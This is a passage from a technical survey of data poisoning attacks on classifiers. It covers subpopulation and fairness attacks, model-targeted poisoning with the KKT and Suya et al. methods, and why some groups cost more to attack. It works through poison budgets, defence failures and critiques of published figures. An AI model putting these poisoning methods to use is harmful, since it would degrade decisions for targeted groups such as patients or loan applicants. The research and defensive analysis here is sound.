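FeatureMatch, the simpler method of Jagielski and colleagues, uses annotated features. The attacker picks a combination of them, such as education, race and gender, and the filter selects everyone who matches that combination exactly. The method suits an attacker who already has a group in mind.

ClusterMatch finds groups without annotations. The attacker trains a network on data similar to the victim's and records how the network's last layer represents each example. The attacker compresses these representations to a few dimensions, sorts them into 100 clusters, and chooses one to target. An input belongs to the target group if its representation is closer to that cluster's centre than to any other. On CIFAR-10, the average target damage for the five worst-hit groups was about 33 points with clusters from the last layer, compared with 19 with clusters of raw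 pixels. Groups that the model separates are easier to attack without affecting their neighbours.

The clusters only partly match categories a person would name. One cluster of faces contained mostly older white men. An attacker with a grudge against a particular group may find no cluster that matches that group.

Label flipping then supplies the poison. For a group with $m$ members in the training data, the attacker takes $\alpha m$ similar examples from the auxiliary data and adds them with a single wrong label. The rate $\alpha$ is relative to the group, so $\alpha = 2$ means two poisoned examples for each clean member, which is still a small share of a large dataset. (Optimising the poisoned images can do better, as the next section explains.)

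### How much damage the attack does

On CIFAR-10, Jagielski and colleagues report that 126 poisoned examples, about 0.5% of the training set, led to a 74% error rate on one group. Their results table instead lists 74 percentage points as the *rise* in error, so the error rate would be higher if the clean model made any mistakes on that group. On UTKFace, a set of face photographs used to classify gender, 29 poisoned examples raised one group's error by 50 percentage points. Both results come from VGG-16, a large image network, with all its layers retrained.

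On Adult, a census dataset used to predict whether someone earns more than \$50,000 a year, the clean model was right 83.7% of the time. The table shows target damage in percentage points, averaged over the groups that had the most damage.

| Groups averaged | Annotated, $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=2$ | Clustered, $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 1 | 31.1 | 46.7 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 37.5 | 66.7 |
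| Worst 5 | 14.3 | 21.0 | 19.5 | 19.1 | 34.3 | 36.7 |
| Worst 10 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 16.0 | 12.1 | 24.0 | 22.4 |

The paper reports that the 66.7-point result used 48 poisoned points. But 48 is the average group size in its table, and two poisoned points per member would be about 96.

More poison did not always do more damage. The worst annotated group lost 46.7 points at $\alpha = 1$ and only 25.0 at $\alpha = 2$. Jagielski and colleagues attribute this to the unpredictable training of neural networks, but the groups are also small. If the groups are as common in the test data as in the training data, the CIFAR-10 result is based on about 50 images and the UTKFace result on about 25 faces. Picking the worst of 100 groups after seeing the test results also favours groups with unlucky samples, so the averages over five and ten groups are better evidence of what an attacker could expect.

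Knowing the architecture of the victim's network helps the attacker but is not necessary. On CIFAR-10, target damage was more than 50 points for the ten worst groups when the clusters came from the victim's architecture, and still about 16 points when they came from a different one.

Choosing targets from one group also helps an attacker who wants specific inputs misclassified but has some freedom over which ones. Witches' Brew, an instance-targeted attack, got 13.4% of its 30 targets misclassified on average when they came from one cluster, and 7.2% when they were chosen at random from one class.

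### Collateral damage as a count

Average collateral damage for the five worst-hit groups was between −0.3 and 2.9 points at $\alpha = 1$. These rates are small compared with the target damage but apply to far more inputs. The last two columns below convert these rates into numbers of errors, using the average group sizes from Jagielski and colleagues.

| Data and model | Target damage | Collateral damage | Extra errors inside, per 10,000 inputs | Extra errors outside |
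|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 61.6 points | 1.3 points | 45 | 129 |
| UTKFace, VGG-16 | 38.5 points | 2.9 points | 21 | 288 |
| IMDB reviews, BERT | 12.9 points | 0.53 points | 14 | 52 |

In all three rows, most of the extra errors fall outside the group. Some of them may be ordinary variation between training runs, since collateral damage was negative for a version of BERT with fewer trainable layers. The attacks still concentrate the damage, because the model is far more likely to make an error on an input in the group than on one outside it. But an attacker who loses something from each error outside the group may lose more than they gain from the attack.

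### Defences, and a proof about what they cannot do

TRIM, a defence against indiscriminate poisoning, trains a model, deletes the examples with the highest loss and repeats. Jagielski and colleagues tested it and Sever, which looks for unusual gradients, on four UTKFace groups. They told both defences exactly how many poisoned points to look for. At $\alpha = 2$, the target damage in points was:

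| Group | No defence | TRIM | Sever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| 2 | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| 3 | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 24 | 26 | 18 |

TRIM removed the damage in one group and slightly increased it in another. It can make the damage worse if, for example, a group has 20 clean examples and the attacker adds 30 with the opposite label. The model then learns the attacker's label, so the clean examples have the high losses and TRIM deletes them instead of the poison.

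Defences designed for backdoors did little better. Activation clustering, which looks for small anomalous subsets of the training data, found every poisoned face in one UTKFace test, but it also deleted a quarter of the training set, and target damage fell only from 22 points to 19. On film reviews, it found 45% of the poison, and target damage fell from 51 points to 48.

Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some attacks have no purely algorithmic defence. The proof assumes that

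- the data consists of $k$ groups that do not overlap, and the learner knows which group each input belongs to
- there are two classes, and the learner gives a whole group the same label
- it chooses that label using only the training labels inside the group, to make as few errors as possible.

The attacker adds a copy of the smallest group with every label flipped. Half the group's labels are now original and half are flipped, and the data don't show which half is genuine, so the learner can do no better than guess. With $n$ training examples in $k$ groups, the smallest group has at most $n/k$ members, so the attack needs at most $n/k$ points. It often needs far fewer. For example, if a dataset has 1,000 examples in five groups and one group is expected to supply 1% of them, 20 points are nearly always enough, whereas $n/k$ is 200.

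*Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to any group, for an attacker who flips existing labels. The paper gives the number of flips as about twice the group's expected size, which is more than the attacker could usually make, but its argument only requires flipping just over half of the group's labels.

Real models meet these assumptions only partly. Nearest-neighbour classifiers can come close, but a neural network also learns from similar examples outside the group. Jagielski and colleagues note that no group fell to 0% accuracy, even at $\alpha = 2$. The theorem also does not cover a defender with information from outside the training data. Carefully labelling even a few dozen members of the group and testing the model on them reveals the attack, but it is hard to know which groups to check.

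### Larger models and single groups

Gupta and colleagues suspected that larger networks would be easier to attack because they can fit one group's labels without adjusting to its neighbours. They ran 1,626 poisoning experiments on Adult, CivilComments (online comments labelled as toxic or not) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities). At $\alpha = 1$, target damage was 82%, 27% and 0% higher in the largest models than in the smallest on the three datasets. At $\alpha = 2$, it was 89%, 45% and 22% higher.

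Model size mattered most for groups of intermediate size. For a group of 314 non-toxic comments tagged as relating to Buddhists, target damage was 2 points for BERT Tiny and 82 for BERT Medium. For the largest groups, model size made almost no difference at the highest poisoning rates, presumably because the attacker was changing a large part of the dataset. The smallest groups were hard to damage with any model, and their target damage averaged 4 points on CivilComments and 9 on CelebA.

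In the 2020 study, the groups from the Adult dataset had at most 100 members and one lost 46.7 points, so Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that attacks on small annotated groups appear infeasible is too general. Adult's groups may be easier to single out because the dataset lists a person's education, race and gender directly, while a model has to infer hair colour or age from a photograph.

The Buddhist example also uses the true label to define the group, whereas the filter in the original definition depends only on the input. Every clean member of the group is a non-toxic comment about Buddhists, so the attack makes the model flag harmless comments. Toxic comments about Buddhists are outside the group.

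Gupta and colleagues do not report collateral damage, so their experiments do not show whether larger models also confine the damage better. The 2020 results suggest they may not. Training all of VGG-16's layers on UTKFace, instead of only the last, raised target damage for the five worst groups from 13 points to 39, but also raised collateral damage from 0.3 points to 2.9.

### Rare classes and errors in one direction

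*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) tests a classifier that identifies vehicles by sound. Flipping 48 training labels, 0.5% of the total, made it classify 95.7% of trucks as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The paper argues that an attack on a class with share $\beta$ of the data can lower overall accuracy by at most $\beta$, whatever the method. This bound is the formula for overall error with collateral damage set to zero, so it holds only for attacks that cause none. The unchanged accuracy is also surprising, because trucks make up about 3% of the data. Misclassifying nearly all of them should lower accuracy by almost 3 points, unless the clean model already missed many trucks or the poisoned one improved on other classes.

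*(A)iSpy* (2026) uses a class-targeted version of the objective on larger image models. The attacker flips labels during the last two training epochs (passes through the data) so that the model assigns a chosen label to inputs from one class. Accuracy on the other classes fell by at most 0.7 points.

In medicine, an attacker may care about only one direction of error. Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, changed "pneumonia" to "no finding" in the training labels of chest X-rays from one sex or age group at a time. They scored each attack by how fast the group's rate of missed pneumonia diverged from the overall rate as they flipped more labels. Poisoning the labels of patients aged 60 to 80 gave a score of 2.54 for that group, but also 1.74 for those aged 40 to 60, because the model had not learned the attacker's exact age boundaries. The effect carried over to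 X-rays from two outside datasets, with scores of 2.45 and 2.41.

Kulkarni and colleagues call these attacks undetectable because the model keeps working overall. This claim is plausible for small groups but not for women or men as a whole. If half of all pneumonia patients are women and the attack raises the share of their cases that the model misses by 40 percentage points, the overall share of missed cases rises by 20 points.

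### Attacks on fairness

Some attackers want to widen the difference between two groups. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, use a ratio known as disparate impact:

$$\frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid \text{unprivileged})}{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid \text{privileged})}$$

Here $\hat{Y} = 1$ is the favourable decision, such as granting a loan. The attacker tries to make the ratio as small as possible. A US guideline for employers treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) also measures the *equality of opportunity difference*, which compares favourable decisions only among people whose correct label is favourable.

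A hypothetical example shows how these measures differ from error on one group. A lender judges 100 people in an unprivileged group U and 100 in a privileged group P. Fifty in each group are creditworthy, and before the attack the lender approves exactly those people.

| Effect of the attack | Rise in error, U | Rise in error, P | Disparate impact | Opportunity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses 20 creditworthy people in U | 20 points | 0 | 30/50 = 0.60 | 40 points |
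| Approves 30 uncreditworthy people in P | 0 | 30 points | 50/80 = 0.63 | 0 |
| Refuses 20 creditworthy and approves 20 uncreditworthy people in U | 40 points | 0 | 50/50 = 1.00 | 40 points |

A subpopulation attacker who targets U would choose the last attack, which does twice as much target damage as the first. That attack does not help an attacker who wants disparate impact, because the wrong approvals cancel out the wrong refusals. Approving more people in P lowers the ratio without directly harming anyone in U, but those errors would count as collateral damage under the subpopulation objective.

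The *difference* between the two approval rates fits the general template. It pays for each approval in P and charges for each approval in U, whatever the correct decision was. The ratio doesn't fit, since it divides one average by another. Neither has a useful gradient, so Solans and colleagues maximise a surrogate on clean validation data:

$$\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unprivileged}} \ell(\theta;\, x_i, +1) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{privileged}} \ell(\theta;\, x_j, -1)$$

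The formula gives every unprivileged person a favourable label and every privileged person an unfavourable one, and the attacker pushes the model away from those labels. $\lambda$ makes the two groups count equally.

On COMPAS, a dataset of 6,167 offenders used to predict reoffending, the attack increased unfairness with a smaller effect on accuracy. An attack designed only to lower accuracy changed fairness far less. On artificial data, most of the gap came from wrongly favourable decisions for the privileged group, while wrongful refusals in the unprivileged group became less common. Solans and colleagues suggest that this happened because the attack is meant to maintain accuracy, but their surrogate contains no term for accuracy.

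Mehrabi and colleagues put accuracy into the objective explicitly:

$$\ell_{\text{acc}} + \lambda\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (z_i - \bar{z})\, d_\theta(x_i)$$

Here $z_i$ encodes the person's group, $\bar{z}$ is its average, and $d_\theta(x_i)$ is the signed distance from the decision boundary. The sum is large when one group lies mostly on the favourable side and the other mostly on the unfavourable side. As $\lambda$ increases, the attack shifts from mainly lowering accuracy to mainly widening the gap between groups. Distances can keep growing after the decision has changed, so an attack can score higher on this surrogate by moving people who are already on the side the attacker wants.

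The other method, the anchoring attack, needs no gradients. It places poisoned points near the data points of real people from the same group but gives them the opposite label, which is favourable for the privileged group and unfavourable for the other. In the experiments, the distance between the poisoned and real points was zero, so the attack amounted to flipping labels in opposite directions for the two groups.

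Across three datasets with gender as the protected attribute, the covariance attack widened the gap most, and an accuracy-only attack again had little effect on it. Both attacks usually beat the surrogate of Solans and colleagues, but Mehrabi and colleagues describe that surrogate without its relabelling step. If their code also omitted the step, they compared their attacks with one that only raises errors in both groups.

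*Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (2021) also presents attacks on accuracy and fairness together, and calls them indiscriminate because they do not target specific test examples. Under this report's definitions, an attack on fairness alone is neither indiscriminate nor a subpopulation attack, because the attacker's objective depends on how two groups compare.

### Who needs the damage to stay inside the group

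Some attackers lose money when the rest of the system gets worse. A seller who poisons a marketplace's classifier to block a rival's listings still needs customers to find the other products there, so every error outside the targeted group costs the seller money, even if nobody discovers the attack. Other attackers only need to keep collateral damage below the level at which the operators investigate, and damage below that level does not hurt them.

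The two objectives can lead to different attacks. Suppose the system handles 100,000 inputs a day, 1,000 of them from the group, and its operators investigate if overall accuracy falls by 2 percentage points.

| | Attack X | Attack Y |
|---|---|---|
| Target damage | 40 points | 90 points |
| Collateral damage | 0.1 points | 0.9 points |
| Extra errors inside the group | 400 | 900 |
| Extra errors outside the group | 99 | 891 |
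| Fall in overall accuracy | 0.50 points | 1.79 points |

An attacker who only wants to avoid notice should choose Y, which causes more than twice as many errors inside the group as X and stays under the limit. But if an error outside the group costs the seller as much as one inside it earns, X is worth 301 to the seller and Y is worth 9. In the template, the seller's objective subtracts a fixed $\lambda$ for each point of collateral damage, while the objective of the attacker who fears discovery limits the fall in overall accuracy. That limit also counts damage inside the group, so if the group is large, the attacker may have to cause fewer errors there too.

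Whether operators notice an attack depends on what they measure. If they check accuracy separately for each neighbourhood, both attacks are obvious, even with no collateral damage. An attacker worried about discovery would then prefer a group that nobody monitors, such as a cluster with no obvious name.

Attackers usually limit a backdoor's collateral damage to keep the backdoor hidden. *Jigsaw Puzzle* gives this reason for protecting only one author's malware. That malware author might also want rivals' malware to be caught, for example if they compete for the same infected computers, and would then want a narrow backdoor even if the scanner's owner never looked for one.

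Mehrabi and colleagues describe one attacker who makes a government agency's model unfair to discredit the agency, and another who profits from biased credit decisions. The second needs the bias to go unnoticed for as long as possible, while the first needs people to notice it once the model is in use. The first attacker still has a reason to keep decisions about other groups accurate, because wrongful refusals in those groups would narrow the gap between them and the targeted group.

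## Encoding the goal as a target model, and why some groups cost more to attack

Many different models would refuse every applicant from one neighbourhood and leave other decisions alone. As Lu and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper, a poisoning goal defines a set $\mathcal{W}$ of acceptable models, and the attack succeeds if training ends at any one of them. An attacker who pays for each poisoned example wants the cheapest:

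$$\min_{\theta_p \in \mathcal{W}} \; n(\theta_p)$$

Here $n(\theta_p)$ is the number of poisoned examples needed to make training produce the parameters $\theta_p$. Searching the whole set can be infeasible, so *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) splits the work into two steps. The attacker first picks one *target model*, whose parameters already give the behaviour the attacker wants, and then chooses poisoned examples that steer training towards it.

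The goal affects only the first step, so the same second step works for a subpopulation attack and for an attack on overall accuracy. However, the second step optimises a stand-in for the goal. An attack can reach its target model exactly and still need several times more poisoning points than necessary, because another model that meets the goal was easier to reach.

### Finding a target model

Mei and Zhu introduced target models into poisoning attacks in 2015. The usual method for finding one comes from *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, which calls target models "decoy parameters". The attacker trains a model on clean data, takes the examples it fits worst, flips their labels, and adds several copies of them to the clean data. The attacker then trains a second model on the combined data and uses it as the target.

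Training on flipped labels tends to give the target a high error rate. Its loss on the clean data stays fairly low, because the clean model was already inclined to give those examples the flipped label. If $\bar{L}$ is the average loss, $\theta_c$ the clean model and $D_{\text{flip}}$ the set of flipped copies, then

$$\bar{L}(\theta_p; D_{\text{tr}}) \;\le\; \bar{L}(\theta_c; D_{\text{tr}}) + \frac{|D_{\text{flip}}|}{|D_{\text{tr}}|}\, \bar{L}(\theta_c; D_{\text{flip}})$$

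Suppose there is one flipped copy for every five clean examples, and the clean model has an average loss of 0.10 on the clean data and 0.30 on the flipped copies. The target model's average loss on the clean data is then at most $0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.16$.

A target model is easier to reach if it has a low loss on the clean data. Training minimizes the total loss on the clean and poisoned data, so if the target fits the clean data badly, some other model will probably have a lower total loss, and training will find that one instead.

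The attacker can produce many candidates by varying which examples to flip and how many copies to add. For the Enron emails, the 2018 paper generated 99 candidates and dropped every one that had both a lower test error and a higher clean loss than some other candidate. It then tried the remaining 48.

### Two ways to choose the poison

The *KKT attack*, from the same paper, takes its name from the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which hold at the solution of an optimisation problem. Once the attacker has fixed the target, the average gradient of the clean data at that point is a known vector $g$, which the poison's gradients have to cancel. The attacker therefore solves

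$$\min_{x_+,\,x_-,\,\varepsilon_+,\,\varepsilon_-} \big\| g + \varepsilon_+ \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta_p; x_+, +1) + \varepsilon_- \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta_p; x_-, -1) \big\|^2, \qquad \varepsilon_+ + \varepsilon_- = \varepsilon$$

The poison consists of copies of two examples, one from each class, with $\varepsilon_+$ and $\varepsilon_-$ setting the number of copies. In theory, two distinct examples are enough for logistic regression and for a linear *support vector machine* (SVM), a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss. This attack does not need to compute the derivative of the trained parameters, the step that made the two-level problem slow. On Enron it reached 17% error in 27 seconds, while an attack that followed that derivative took 286 minutes. However, the attacker has to choose the number of poisoned examples in advance and rerun the optimisation to try a different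 number.

Suya and colleagues instead add one example at a time. Starting with no poison, their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Train a model $\theta_t$ on the clean data and the poison so far.
2. Find the example on which this model's loss exceeds the target's loss by the most:

$$(x^*, y^*) = \arg\max_{x,\,y} \; \ell(\theta_t; x, y) - \ell(\theta_p; x, y)$$

3. Add that example to the poison.

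If the current model has a loss of 3.0 on the chosen example and the target has a loss of 0.5, adding the example reduces the current model's lead in total loss by 2.5, the most that any single example could.

The attacker can stop when the budget runs out, when the model makes enough errors, or when the largest loss difference falls below some small number $\epsilon$. In the last case the current model is *$\epsilon$-close* to the target, meaning its loss never exceeds the target's by more than $\epsilon$ at any point.

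### Convergence and the minimum number of points

Suya and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches any target that some training set could produce. The proof requires a convex loss and a suitable *regulariser* $R(\theta)$, a penalty that discourages large parameters during training.

The proof treats each poisoned example as one round of a game. In each round, the latest model incurs its loss on the next poisoned example. Over $T$ rounds, the *regret* $\alpha(T)$ limits how far the total loss of these successive models can exceed that of the best single fixed model. The target is also a fixed model, so their total loss can exceed the target's by at most $\alpha(T)$.

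The clean data count as an extra round at the start, in which the clean model does better than the target. Moving that advantage to the other side of the inequality leaves the sum of the $T$ loss differences on the poisoned examples. Each of these is the largest difference at its step, because of how the algorithm chooses examples. The smallest of them cannot exceed their average, so within $T$ steps some model is $\epsilon$-close to the target with

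$$\epsilon = \frac{\alpha(T) + L(\theta_p; D_{\text{tr}}) - L(\theta_c; D_{\text{tr}}) + N C_R \big(R(\theta_p) - R(\theta_c)\big)}{\gamma\, T}$$

Here $L$ is the total loss, $N$ is the number of clean examples, $C_R$ is the weight on the regulariser, and $\gamma$ is a positive constant that depends on the target and the task. The theorem in the main text omits the term with $R$, but the proof in the appendix includes it. Regret grows only as fast as $\log T$, so $\epsilon$ shrinks roughly as $\log T / T$. (The abstract gives a slower rate, $1/\sqrt{T}$.)

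A second theorem gives the fewest poisoned examples that could produce the target by any method:

$$|D_p| \;\ge\; \sup_{\theta} \; \frac{L(\theta_p; D_{\text{tr}}) - L(\theta; D_{\text{tr}}) + N C_R \big(R(\theta_p) - R(\theta)\big)}{\sup_{x,y} \big(\ell(\theta; x, y) - \ell(\theta_p; x, y)\big) + C_R \big(R(\theta) - R(\theta_p)\big)}$$

Training will end at the target only if no rival model $\theta$ has a lower total loss. The attacker therefore needs at least as many poisoned examples as the rival's lead on the clean data divided by the most that one poisoned example can reduce that lead. Ignoring the regulariser, suppose the target has a total clean loss of 500 and a rival has 300. If one poisoned example can reduce the rival's lead by at most 4, the attacker needs at least $200 / 4 = 50$ of them. Any rival gives a valid minimum, so Suya and colleagues compute one for every intermediate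 model that their algorithm produces and keep the highest.

Lu and colleagues show that least-squares regression has no such minimum, because its loss does not limit how much one example can help the attacker. If poisoned values can be arbitrarily large, any share of poison above zero can produce any target model.

### Results on Adult, MNIST and Dogfish

For their subpopulation attacks, Suya and colleagues used 15,682 training examples from the Adult census data. They sorted people into 20 clusters and kept only the low-income members of each. They picked three of these groups that the clean model classified perfectly, and built target models that labelled every member as high-income. The minimum in the table comes from the second theorem, and they could compute it only for the SVM.

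| Model | Group | Poisoned examples | Minimum | Group accuracy, new attack | Group accuracy, KKT attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 1 | 1,866 | 1,667 | 0.5% | 15.4% |
| SVM | 2 | 2,097 | 1,831 | 0.0% | 6.9% |
| SVM | 3 | 2,163 | 1,863 | 0.3% | 20.3% |
| Logistic regression | 1 | 2,005 | – | 0.4% | 24.3% |
| Logistic regression | 2 | 1,630 | – | 0.5% | 95.8% |
| Logistic regression | 3 | 2,428 | – | 0.6% | 60.2% |

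The attack on the first SVM group used 1,866 poisoning examples, 12% more than the minimum needed to produce the same model, so choosing better examples could reduce the number only slightly. But that number is also equal to 12% of the training set, which is a lot of poison for one group.

The final column makes the KKT attack look worse than it was on that group, where it did more damage than the new attack at three of the five budgets tested. Its main weakness on the SVM was unreliability. It cut accuracy to 1.1% with 1,493 examples, but only to 15.4% with 1,866. On logistic regression, its optimisation problem is much harder, and it often failed.

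For attacks on overall accuracy, the researchers built targets with test errors of roughly 5% to 30%. These are the SVM results:

| Data | Intended error | Poisoned examples (share of training set) | Minimum | Accuracy, new attack | Accuracy, KKT attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1s and 7s | 5% | 1,737 (13%) | 874 | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| MNIST 1s and 7s | 10% | 5,458 (42%) | 3,850 | 90.2% | 90.2% |
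| MNIST 1s and 7s | 15% | 6,192 (48%) | 4,904 | 85.9% | 82.7% |
| Dogfish | 10% | 32 (1.8%) | 15 | 89.8% | 90.3% |
| Dogfish | 20% | 89 (4.9%) | 45 | 82.0% | 82.3% |
| Dogfish | 30% | 169 (9.4%) | 83 | 71.7% | 71.8% |

The two attacks were about equally effective here, except that KKT did better on the hardest MNIST target. On logistic regression, the new attack did much better. With the largest budgets, it cut accuracy to 87.1% on MNIST and 72.5% on Dogfish, compared with 97.1% and 99.5% for KKT.

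Several of the computed minimums are only about half the number of examples the attack used, so either a more efficient attack exists or the true minimum is higher than the computed one.

### When a target meets the goal but costs too much

The minimum applies to one target model, and an attacker who only cares about the goal can often get below it by choosing another. Suya and colleagues tried an improved recipe that updates the model between rounds of label flipping, instead of always using the original clean model to find badly fitted examples. This produced targets with nearly the same error rates and lower clean loss. The table shows how many poisoned examples it took to get 0.1-close to each target on MNIST 1s and 7s.

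| Intended error | Clean loss, original target | Clean loss, improved target | Examples, original | Examples, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,255 | 1,767 | 2,170 | 1,340 |
| 10% | 4,941 | 3,233 | 5,810 | 2,432 |
| 15% | 5,428 | 4,642 | 6,762 | 3,206 |

For 15% error, the improved target needed 3,206 poisoning examples. Reaching the model that the earlier attack produced would have taken at least 4,904, so changing the target saved more than choosing better poison could have. The clean loss fell by 14%, while the number of examples fell by 53%. Clean loss is therefore a useful guide to how many examples an attack needs, but the two are not proportional.

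In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) illustrate the effect with two-feature data, where each example is a point on a plane and a linear SVM is a straight line between the classes. They chose one group of points and two target lines that both misclassified the whole group. Making the SVM misclassify half the group took 87 poisoned examples with the first line as the target and 647 with the second.

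The second line also changed predictions for many dots outside the group, which didn't help the attacker's goal. The algorithm still used some of its poison to reproduce those changes, because it chooses poison by comparing the current model with the target over all possible inputs. The clean examples outside the group pulled the line back, so the attack needed more poison to overcome them.

A target may also be useful even if the attack never reaches it. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks* found that aiming for an unattainable model with high error could do more damage than exactly reaching one with modest error. Suya and colleagues found that attackers often needed fewer examples to meet their goal when the target had low clean loss but made more errors than the goal required. The attacker can stop once the error rate is high enough.

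With a target of 15% error chosen this way, 30% poison cut accuracy on MNIST 1s and 7s to 84.3%. The min-max attack, which directly maximises training loss, left it at 92.9%. At 5% poison the accuracies were much closer, at 96.2% and 97.0% respectively.

The model produced by an inefficient attack can serve as the target for a more efficient one. A label-flipping attack needed 6,510 examples to raise the error on the same digits to 5%. Suya and colleagues used the resulting model as their target and achieved a similar error with 1,737 examples.

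### Which groups are hard to attack

Rose and colleagues used target models to measure how much harder some groups are to attack than others. They define a group's *difficulty* as the smallest number of poisoned examples that makes the model misclassify at least half of the group's members, divided by the number of clean training examples. A difficulty of 0.02 means two poisoned examples for every hundred clean ones.

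They generated 1,430 two-feature datasets with different distances between the classes and different amounts of label noise. They sorted each dataset into 16 clusters and kept the members of one class, which gave 21,908 groups. In 9,591 of these, the clean model already misclassified half the members, so there was nothing to attack, which left 12,317 non-trivial groups. On the Adult dataset, they formed groups by matching up to three features, such as education and type of work, and kept only low-income people. This gave 4,338 groups, of which 2,736 were non-trivial.

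For each group, they built target models that misclassified between 50% and 100% of its members, attacked with each one, and then attacked again using the resulting models as new targets. They also ran the KKT attack with smaller budgets than had already succeeded. KKT never produced the smallest successful attack. The second round of targets produced it for 30% of the synthetic groups but for only three groups on Adult.

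When the classes overlapped, attacking nearly any group took little poison. In one such dataset, the hardest of the four illustrated groups needed poison equal to 3.5% of the training set. In a dataset with well-separated classes, the amount ranged from just over 5% to just under 36%.

Rose and colleagues tested four possible explanations for the differences:

- the smallest difference in clean loss between the clean model and a target that misclassifies at least half the group
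- the clean model's accuracy on the group
- the clean model's loss on the group
- the group's size.

Only the first was strongly correlated with difficulty, on both the synthetic data and Adult. In the two-feature data, a straight line can sometimes tilt to misclassify a group at the edge of its class without affecting many other examples. If confidently classified examples surround the group, any line that misclassifies it will misclassify them too. The group's size, accuracy and loss do not capture what surrounds it. Two groups in the well-separated dataset had similar sizes, perfect clean accuracy and about the same distance from the decision boundary, yet attacking one took twice as many poisoned examples as attacking the other.

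This correlation is partly expected, because the researchers calculated the loss difference from the same kind of target models that they gave to the attack, and the first theorem already links that difference to the number of examples the attack needs. The result is still useful in practice, because anyone with the training data can estimate how hard a group is to attack without running the full attack. It also shows that the more obvious explanations fail.

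An everyday description of the group is a less reliable guide to how hard the attack will be. Rose and colleagues looked at the share of people who match a group's description but have the opposite label. Among perfectly classified groups of similar size in the Adult dataset, a higher share tended to make the attack easier, because those people's labels already favour the attacker. But the difficulty still varied widely among groups with nearly the same share.

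Two groups of low-income women in clerical jobs differed only in recorded relationship status. The difficulty was 0.07 for those listed as "not in family" and 0.02 for those listed as "unmarried". With 15,682 training examples, those difficulties correspond to about 1,098 poisoned examples for the first group and 314 for the second.

Whole datasets also differ in how vulnerable they are to poisoning. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked undefended linear SVMs with 3% poison. Error rose by less than 4 percentage points on MNIST 1s and 7s, by about 9 on Dogfish and by more than 30 on Enron. The strongest attacks, including KKT and the target-model attack, performed similarly in most cases, which suggests that the variation comes mostly from the data.

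The 2023 paper proves that, on simplified data where each class follows a bell curve, a linear model can resist poisoning if the classes are far apart and vary little, and if the attacker can only use examples from a small range. A low error rate before the attack does not guarantee resistance. Poisoning still raised the error by more than 30 points after the researchers removed the 3% of Enron emails closest to the decision boundary.

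A dataset can contain vulnerable groups even when attacks barely reduce overall accuracy. None of the attacks in the 2023 paper reduced overall accuracy on Adult by much with 3% poison, but 2% was enough to make the model misclassify half the women listed as unmarried and in clerical jobs.

### Half the group or all of it

Rose and colleagues chose the 50% threshold after trying 100%. When an attack had to get every member of a group misclassified, a few outliers often determined how hard the attack was. If one member lies far inside its own class, the attacker has to push the decision boundary past it and the clean examples in between, even if the rest of the group is easy to get misclassified.

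In Suya and colleagues' results for the first Adult group, the damage accumulates unevenly. The accuracies below are theirs. The last column is calculated from hypothetical figures, with each percentage point of error on the group worth \$100 to the attacker and each poisoned example costing \$4.

| Poisoned examples | Group accuracy | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 373 | 98.4% | −\$1,332 |
| 746 | 51.6% | \$1,856 |
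| 1,120 | 35.6% | \$1,960 |
| 1,493 | 2.7% | \$3,758 |
| 1,866 | 0.5% | \$2,486 |

The first 373 examples had almost no effect, and the last 373 added only 2.2 points of error. At these prices, the attacker should choose the 1,493-example attack. An attacker whose objective required complete success would keep paying for the last few members, and one whose objective stopped at 50% error would give up about half the available profit.

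Some attackers do have a threshold. If a benefits office suspends its automated system for a group once half of the decisions are wrong, an attacker who wants the suspension may gain nothing from further errors. An attacker who needs one particular person misclassified has to target that person, even if they are an outlier and take more effort to attack. In both cases the researcher should derive the threshold from the attacker's payoff.

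The threshold also determines which groups count as already beaten. A group with 55% error before the attack is trivial under a 50% threshold, but an attacker who wants 90% error must still raise it by 35 percentage points. The excluded synthetic and Adult groups could therefore vary widely in difficulty under a stricter goal.

### Neural networks and incomplete knowledge

The convergence proof doesn't cover neural networks, because their losses are not convex. Suya and colleagues tried the attack on a small three-layer network that distinguishes 1s from 7s. The largest loss difference shrank as expected, but accuracy on the group under attack fell by less than 2 points, even with more than one poisoned example for every two clean ones. The researchers suspect the cause is a mismatch between the loss and the attacker's objective.

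Restricting the poison to real digits with wrong labels made the attack work better. It then beat random label flipping by a wide margin when the attacker knew the network's starting parameters, and still beat it when the attacker didn't, though those results varied a lot. The attack was unstable on convolutional networks.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, found that difficulty also varies widely for instance-targeted attacks on deep networks. They took 100 airplane photographs from CIFAR-10 and tried to get each one classified as each of the nine other classes, using 1% poison and eight trials per combination. The average success rate was 78.94%, but the attack succeeded in every trial for 58.67% of the combinations and in less than 40% of trials for 17.44% of them.

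To predict these differences, they build a rough target model for a single input $x$ without any poisoning. Starting from the clean parameters, they take one step in the direction that most increases the probability of the wrong label $t$, and measure the smallest step that produces it:

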